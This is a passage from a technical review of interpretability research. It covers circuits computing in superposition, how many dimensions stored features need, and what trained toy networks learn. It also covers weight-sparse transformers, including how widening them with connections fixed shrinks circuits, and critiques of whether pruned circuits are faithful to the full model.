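The corrected construction has no attention or residual stream. Its *D* is the size of an MLP layer that reads directly from the previous layer, so the formula does not give the width a transformer's residual stream needs.

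### A hand-coded test

A test with hand-set weights shows how much the missing constants matter. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits of four neurons each, more than twice the 250 that would fit if no circuits shared neurons. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, five times in a row, but only if an on/off signal was 1. Two of its neurons handled the vector, and the other two removed any error below 0.25 from the signal at each layer.

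These circuits violated one of the assumptions because they all process the on/off signal in the same way, so their weights are correlated. The construction therefore needed a separate embedding for the average weights.

With one circuit active, every circuit did better than the baseline of guessing the average result on the first two rotations, and the average circuit did so on four. With two active, the first rotation was the only one on which every circuit beat this baseline. With three active, at least one circuit failed to beat it even on the first rotation. Without constants or logarithms, the formula would allow 62,500 circuits with one active and about 6,900 with three.

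The failures came from a chain reaction. Once errors on the on/off signals passed 0.25, they switched on neurons that should have stayed at zero, which let in more noise and switched on still more neurons. The error estimates were accurate only while $Td^2/D^2$ stayed below about 0.004. In this network, that limit is 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing. If the same cut-off applied to a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, that network could hold 25,000 such circuits, compared with 2,500 without sharing, but the test was too small to check this.

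Better designs may exist for particular tasks. In this task, for example, the on/off signals never change, so a network could store them once and copy them forward instead of recomputing them at every layer.

### How many dimensions the stored features need

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) concerns the dimension of the vector that the neurons read, which is closer to the width of a residual stream. Li, Jiang and colleagues gave *m* features random directions in one vector and activated *k* of them. Each pair of features had its own neuron, which added up how strongly the vector pointed in the two directions. Apart from interference, the sum is 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is, so the neuron can use a threshold of 1.5 or slightly higher. The higher threshold helps because inactive features far outnumber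 active ones, so the largest interference among the inactive ones is more extreme.

Li and colleagues calculated how many dimensions the vector needs under two standards. The stricter one requires the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero, and the other requires the probability that all outputs are right to approach 1. The table gives the results for a million features with 100 active. In the formulas, $\lambda_0^2 = 2\log(m-k)$ and $\lambda_1^2 = 2\log k$, where $m-k$ is the number of inactive features and $k$ is the number of active ones.

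| Standard | Neuron threshold | Full formula | Dimensions | Limiting formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 1.5 | $8k(\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_0^2)$ | 29,500 | $16k \log m$ | 22,100 |
| All outputs right | 1.5 | $4k(\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)^2$ | 27,500 | $8k \log m$ | 11,100 |
| Expected errors | Optimised | $2k\big(\sqrt{2}\lambda_1 + \sqrt{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_0^2}\big)^2$ | 21,500 | $4k \log m$ | 5,500 |
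| All outputs right | Optimised | $k(3\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)^2$ | 20,600 | $2k \log m$ | 2,800 |

The limiting formulas, with constants of 16, 8, 4 and 2, apply only when log *k* is negligible next to log *m*. Here log *k* is a third of log *m*. With 100 active features, the model would need 10²⁰⁰ features for that ratio to fall to 1%. In the last row, the limiting formula is too low by a factor of more than seven.

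Even the full formulas are approximations for large *k*. Li and colleagues use a finite-size correction that lowers the last figure to about 13,800. In simulations with *k* between 64 and 1,024, a network at the corrected threshold got every output right only about 15% of the time, so a reliable network would need somewhat more dimensions. With *k* = 1,024, *m* = *k*⁴ and 35% more dimensions than the corrected threshold, a network with adjusted neuron thresholds got every output right in 3,984 of 4,096 trials, compared with two when the neuron thresholds were 1.5.

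The two standards differ because errors come in clusters. If one feature has unusually large interference, it can cause errors in every pair it belongs to. In an extreme case with *m* = *k*⁶⁴, all 4,096 simulated networks had no errors, but the expected number of errors was about 3 × 10¹⁹, all from a few very rare cases.

The same vector needs $k(\lambda_1 + \lambda_0)^2$, or about 6,900, dimensions to recover each of the million features separately with its own neuron. Computing the ANDs directly takes three times as many dimensions.

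Even the corrected figure of 13,800 exceeds the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3's residual stream. Such computation may still be possible in GPT-3, because no language model needs all 500 billion pairs, and training can produce better directions than random ones. The thresholds also apply only to a single layer and to randomly chosen active features. If the network has to work for every possible set of *k* active features, the required number of dimensions grows as *k*² log *m* rather than *k* log *m*.

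### What trained networks do

An early toy model seemed to show that training can find this kind of solution. The model had 50 neurons and was trained to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. It reached a lower loss than a network that computed the ReLU of 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an accident of the design. The inputs entered a residual stream in random directions that were not quite perpendicular, so each input leaked slightly into the outputs of others. This was equivalent to training the neurons on the target

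$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

where *M* is a fixed matrix that mixes the inputs. The neurons lowered the loss by fitting *Mx*. When Bhagat and colleagues removed *M*, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared, and a network already trained with *M* went straight back to the loss of the simple solution.

Changing the loss function produced a more convincing example. Most training on such tasks minimises the average squared error, which does little to make a network treat features equally. An error of 1 on half the features and none on the others has a mean square of 0.5, almost the same as the 0.49 from an error of 0.7 on all of them. With fourth powers, the averages are 0.5 and 0.24, so spreading the error across all the features gives a much lower loss.

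Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained the same kind of network on the fourth power of the error, without the residual connection that had caused the leak. About two of the 100 inputs were active at a time. The network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the simple solution. Training with exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly across the functions, but squared error again produced the simple solution.

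The trained weights resemble the theoretical constructions. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 such sets. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations to a second input's neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. A description with three numbers (one weight for neurons in the set, one for the rest and one scale for the output) came within 13% of the trained network's loss. The description worked just as well with artificial sets chosen to overlap little, so it makes little difference which neurons an input uses.

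Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried passing the inputs through a separate embedding first, and reduced its dimension from 1,000 to 50. The errors became less even across inputs, with their relative spread rising from 0.03 to 0.20, still far below the simple solution's 1.0. The 50-dimensional embedding is more realistic because the inputs themselves are then in superposition, but they did not work out what the network does in that case.

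Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same dependence on the loss in 400 small trained networks. They measured the smallest interference with which a linear readout could separate each network's features. This was within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum under the fourth-power loss, and 19 to 32 times the minimum under squared error. But random directions also come within 0.05% of the minimum. The number of active features at which linear recovery is still guaranteed was higher in trained networks than in untrained ones, though the advantage shrank from 42% to 18% as the layers grew to 400 neurons.

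On the pairwise AND task, training found a different circuit from the one that Hänni and colleagues had constructed. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, used 100 inputs, usually with three active and 1,000 neurons. Every neuron read every input, with a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four classes:

| Active inputs | Both weights positive | First positive, second negative | First negative, second positive | Both negative |
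|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last classes, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Other inputs add noise, which averages out over the many neurons in each class. The network used this circuit even when it had enough neurons to dedicate one to each pair.

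Newgas estimates that the variance of the error falls as 1/*D* in this dense circuit. In the sparse construction, it falls only about as 1/√*D*, because few neurons connect to both inputs of a pair. The two designs also differ less at this size, because with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the formula for the sparse construction would connect each neuron to 67% of the inputs. With ten or more active inputs, training often found poorer solutions, such as adding the two inputs. The task was also easier than the theoretical one, because the inputs were not in superposition and the readout had as many weights as it needed.

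All these trained networks have only one layer of neurons that compute in superposition, so the propagation error that dominates the corrected construction does not arise in them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks would learn similar codes or something like error-correction layers. In one preliminary experiment, one-layer networks learned sparse connections only when their inputs included added noise that imitated errors from an earlier layer. This fits the theory's prediction that each circuit must use few neurons to keep noise down, but the experiment trained with squared error, which does little to favor keeping circuits separate.

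Real language models may be far below these limits. Early attempts to split GPT-2 small's weights into independent parts rarely found more parts than there are neurons in a layer, let alone close to the square of that number. A model can also store many facts without a separate circuit for each. For example, a single set of neurons could produce "Paris" after both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is".

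## Weight-sparse transformers: widening with the number of connections fixed

The constructions for computing in superposition pack many circuits into shared neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to train models whose circuits share fewer neurons. They forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections. They set the number of non-zero weights separately from the size of the model, so they could widen a model without adding connections. Widening an ordinary dense model adds connections because almost all of its weights are non-zero.

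### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. Most of their experiments used eight layers and a width of 2,048. Each training step has two parts:

1. The training algorithm updates every weight as usual, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each matrix, the weights furthest from zero keep their values, and all the others go back to zero.

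Every matrix has the same fraction of non-zero weights. A model starts dense, and this fraction usually shrinks to its target over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The limit on activations is looser, and about a quarter can be non-zero at each place where a component reads, computes or writes.

Rotating the residual stream makes no difference in a dense model, but in a sparse one it would make many of the zero weights nonzero. Sparse training therefore encourages single coordinates to have a meaning, and researchers can use them as nodes. Gao and colleagues call these coordinates residual channels.

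The models also have one dense part, a table that adds a score for every pair of current and next token, so the sparse weights do not need to memorise bigrams. Width normally limits the rank of the bigram table. The dense table removes this limit, so the limit cannot explain the effect of width in these models.

### Measuring the size of a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, the model closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it follows a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string.

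The nodes in their circuits are very small: single neurons, single channels of an attention head's queries, keys or values, and single residual channels at the point where a component reads or writes them. An edge is one non-zero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, the researchers give every node an on/off switch and train the switches to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes kept}$$

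where λ sets the price of a node. A node that is off keeps its average activation over the training data. The researchers then look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Their measure of interpretability is the number of edges in this circuit, averaged over the 20 tasks with a geometric mean.

By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit from a sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

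Part of the 16-fold gap comes from counting edges. Suppose a circuit has ten channels feeding into ten neurons. In a dense model, this counts as 100 edges even if only a few matter, because the method removes whole nodes, not individual edges. In a sparse model, most of those 100 connections don't exist. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, using models trained on short English stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models beat the dense one, and by a smaller margin. So sparse models still have an advantage when measured in nodes, but it is probably smaller than 16-fold.

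### What happened when the models became wider

To study width, Gao and colleagues increased the hidden dimension, their name for the width of the residual stream, and kept the number of layers constant. They plotted each model's loss on ordinary code against its average circuit size. They labelled the models as having 0.9, 1.9, 3.7, 7.4 or 14.8 million non-zero weights. The plot's colour scale for total parameters, including zeros, runs from 10 million to 1 billion. The losses range from roughly 0.9 to 1.3, and the average circuit sizes from about 500 to 4,000 edges.

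The plot does not give the widths. An eight-layer transformer with the usual proportions has about 96 × d_model² weights outside its embeddings, so the colour scale corresponds to widths from about 300 to 3,200.

Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both. Wider models therefore offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability.

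Gao and colleagues give two reasons. A wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, and it has fewer connections per neuron and per residual channel. The following estimates for 3.7 million non-zero weights show how quickly these quantities change. They assume eight layers and four neurons per residual dimension, and leave out the embeddings:

| Width | Weights, including zeros | Share that is non-zero | Connections per neuron | Bits needed to place one connection | Connections per neuron in a dense model |
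|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 million | 15% | 150 | 4.1 | 1,024 |
| 1,024 | 101 million | 3.7% | 75 | 6.2 | 2,048 |
| 2,048 | 403 million | 0.9% | 38 | 8.2 | 4,096 |

Doubling the width quadruples the number of places a connection can go, so it takes two more bits to specify each connection's position. From the first row to the last, the information in the positions alone doubles from about 15 to 30 million bits. This is a plausible reason for the lower loss, because Adler and Shavit's limit on how many functions a network can compute depends on the number of bits in its weights. Over the same rows, the number of connections per neuron falls by three quarters, so each neuron is less able to take part in many circuits at once.

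A wider sparse model can also do everything a narrower one can, because it could copy the narrower model's connections and leave the new channels unused. This doesn't guarantee that training will find weights that good, but in the plotted models, training found better ones.

The wider models also have more neurons and attention heads, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of widening the residual stream. The researchers usually kept the head dimension at 16, which gives 128 heads per layer at a width of 2,048. The edge count may also favour wider models for the same reason it favours sparse ones. With the number of non-zero weights fixed, doubling the width makes a randomly chosen pair of nodes a quarter as likely to be connected.

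A second measure, which does not count edges, weakly supports the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues replaced each node in a circuit with a switch that could take only two values and checked whether the circuit still worked. If it does, a researcher has to explain only when each node is on, not how strongly. Circuits from larger models with the same number of non-zero weights tended to survive this replacement better, although the results were very noisy. Unlike circuit size, this measure also improved when a model had more non-zero weights, so the two measures capture different aspects of simplicity.

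### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The circuit that the researchers describe in most detail has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A Python string has to end with the kind of quotation mark that opened it, so after `print("Circuits` the model should predict a double quotation mark and a closing bracket. In the model's vocabulary, an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark is a single token, with one version for each kind of mark. The circuit passes through one MLP layer and one attention head:

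| Part of the circuit | Nodes | Edges leading into them |
|---|---|---|
| The first MLP layer reads two channels, one for each kind of opening mark | 2 | – |
| One neuron responds to double marks and another to single ones | 2 | 2 |
| Both neurons write to two further channels | 2 | 4 |
| An attention head in a later layer reads these two channels | 2 | – |
| The head computes a query, a key and a value | 3 | 2 |
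| The head writes to a channel that raises the score of the matching mark | 1 | 1 |

If the activations of the two neurons, *D* (double) and *S* (single), are each 1 when the neuron's mark is present and 0 otherwise, one of the further channels holds *D* + *S*, which is 1 at any opening mark. The other holds *D* − *S*, which is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. The head uses the first channel as its key, so it attends to the opening mark and not to the text in between. It uses the second as its value, so it copies 1 or −1 to the end of the string, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

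The query has no incoming edge because it is nearly constant. Fixing it at one value raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 edges, and 9 of them belong to this circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by following the connections, without test sentences. By comparison, a single neuron in a dense model of width 2,048 has about 4,000 connections.

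### A bracket counter and its predicted failure

In another task, the model has to close a list of numbers with one bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. The circuit counts opening brackets in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a few residual channels, and one value channel of a head in layer 2 adds them up.
2. This head attends equally to all tokens so far, so its output is the average of the value channel over the text. It writes the average to one residual channel as a measure of nesting depth.
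3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. It attends to a default position when the depth is low, and writes a signal for two closing brackets only when the depth is high.

This method can misclassify long lists because it takes an average instead of a count. In a text of 10 tokens, a nested list with 2 opening brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list with 1 has an average of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows until the text has 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, below that of the short flat list.

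Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and its errors tracked the decline of the depth channel. Putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list could also make the model close the list with too many brackets.

Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar averaging method. This evidence is not conclusive, because other ways of tracking brackets could also become less reliable as a list grows.

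This circuit is less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Gao and colleagues merged some duplicate parts by hand, and the circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, resembles an induction circuit. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head finds that place by matching the name. They could only partly explain this third circuit.

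The quotation and bracket circuits come from two models with 118 and 475 million parameters, according to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the published code. The smaller model was trained with a somewhat older method, so the difference in tidiness between the circuits is weak evidence about the effect of width.

### Whether the pruned circuits match the full model

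A small circuit that performs a task may still differ from what the full model does. Drori reproduced the training and pruning methods and found four signs of this problem:

- **Success on a nonsense task.** Drori asked for the word "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, where the real task was to predict "he" or "she". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real task took about 10.
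- **A missing attention pattern.** In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to all tokens and still worked, because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names.
- **Nodes that changed their role.** One node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one.
- **Poor generalisation.** In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. Drori pruned it on sentences in which the two had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these found only the wrong rule. They failed when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model was right 81% of the time.

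Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to averages, as Gao and colleagues did, but later suspected that averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues also showed that removing their circuits harms the model, which makes it less likely that the circuits are just artifacts of the search. They acknowledge that their circuits would not pass stricter tests, such as replacing each supposedly irrelevant activation with one from random text. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but does not reject sparse training itself.

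This objection also applies to the result on width. In a reply to Drori's post, another researcher argued that pruning a very large graph can produce almost any result, because the search can choose which nodes to remove so that their effects cancel conveniently. A wider model has more nodes to choose from, so some of the decrease in circuit size could come from a more successful search rather than from simpler computation. Running the nonsense task at several widths would test this. If circuits for the nonsense task shrink as fast as circuits for real tasks, circuit size is a poor measure of how width affects computation.

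Such comparisons are sensitive to the details of pruning, as Drori found with two main models, of widths 1,024 and 3,072. The pruned models had shorter stream vectors, so the final normalisation scaled up the few contributions that remained. When Drori fixed the scale at its original value to prevent this, the circuits became much larger. They also generalised better in the wider model but worse in the narrower one. Drori suspects that this difference may come from lucky and unlucky pruning settings.

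### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters. Instead of pruning, they set one weight to zero, collected the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write candidate rules as short Python functions. For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else must undo at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all tokens and hold up on ten samples of new text.

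| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12% to 31%. One neuron that detects numbers had nine input weights, and several of those weights had their own rules, such as one for two-digit numbers and another for three-digit numbers.

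This is better evidence than circuit size that sparse training makes a model's parts simpler, because a search over subsets of nodes cannot create the effect. But most non-zero weights still had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and they cannot express anything that depends on the meaning of a longer passage. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not compare models of different widths, so it is unknown whether the share of explainable weights rises as a sparse model widens.

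### The cost of adding width

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, partly because their scattered non-zero weights don't fit into the dense blocks of numbers that chips process fastest. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion without the hardware built for them. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

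They also found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Longer training did not solve this: it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) still lists unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations.

Even the sparse models spread some concepts over several nodes that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that much greater width might fix this, since sparse autoencoders often have millions of features and the sparse models have only thousands of channels. But their training method computes a gradient for every weight, including those set to zero, and by the same estimate as before, an eight-layer model with a width of one million would have about 96 trillion weights.

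### Whether the result applies to dense models

Widening a dense model increases the number of connections per neuron. Going from a width of 512 to 2,048 raises it from 1,024 to 4,096, whereas in the sparse example it falls from 150 to 38. So one of the two reasons that Gao and colleagues give doesn't apply to dense models. The other applies only in part, because a wider dense model has more room but nothing stops it from spreading each concept over all the new dimensions.

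An experiment on MLP layers suggests that adding neurons alone helps only a little. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on children's stories, with a residual stream of 256 dimensions and between 256 and 16,384 neurons per MLP layer. In some models, only the few most active neurons in each layer could pass on their output. To score a neuron, a language model described the texts that activated it, then used that description to predict whether other texts would activate it too. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

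| Neurons per layer | Neurons allowed to be active | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | All | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | All | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | All | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Making the layer 32 times as wide raised the score by 0.10, and limiting the number of active neurons at that width raised it by another 0.20. The limit made the model's predictions somewhat worse, but a modest increase in width made up for this. In the fitted formula, going from 64 active neurons to 8 has the same effect on the loss as dividing the layer's width by 2.3. Korznikov and colleagues widened the MLP layers, not the residual stream, and restricted activations instead of weights, so their results are only indirect evidence about the models of Gao and colleagues. Still, the results support the view that width makes a model easier to interpret mainly when something else forces the model to use the extra width sparingly.

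Gao and colleagues looked for a more direct link by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before each attention and MLP layer, a pair of learned maps, called a bridge, translates the dense model's stream into the sparse model's and back. Training penalizes changes in predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. In the first test, they switched the channel that records the type of quotation mark from double to single. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second, they changed a channel that signals whether a line should end in a colon, as lines starting with "while" do. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

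The bridges show that a channel found in a sparse model can correspond to a direction that the dense model uses. They don't show that the two models have the same circuits, because training pushed the sparse model to imitate the dense one, and the tests covered only two channels in four-layer models. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary and did not test whether the match improves with width.

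Another approach is to make a dense model sparse after training. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximated each of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices as a product of two sparse matrices, whose shared dimensions serve as the nodes of a circuit. After further training of the non-zero entries, the model had a loss of 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same 26.8 million non-zero weights, had a loss of 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally good. On the other two, one of which was indirect object identification, removing the circuit from the model trained to be sparse did little or no harm, so the circuit was not necessary for the task. About a third of this model's weights were non-zero, a much larger share than in Gao and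 colleagues' models, so their circuits may not have this problem.

The effect of width in dense models would be fairly easy to test directly. OpenAI has released three dense models trained on the same Python data, and the larger two are two and four times as wide as the smallest. Researchers could prune all three on the 20 tasks, count nodes as well as edges, and include a nonsense task as a control. If the circuits for the real tasks did not shrink with width, the improvement in the sparse models would depend on holding the number of connections fixed.
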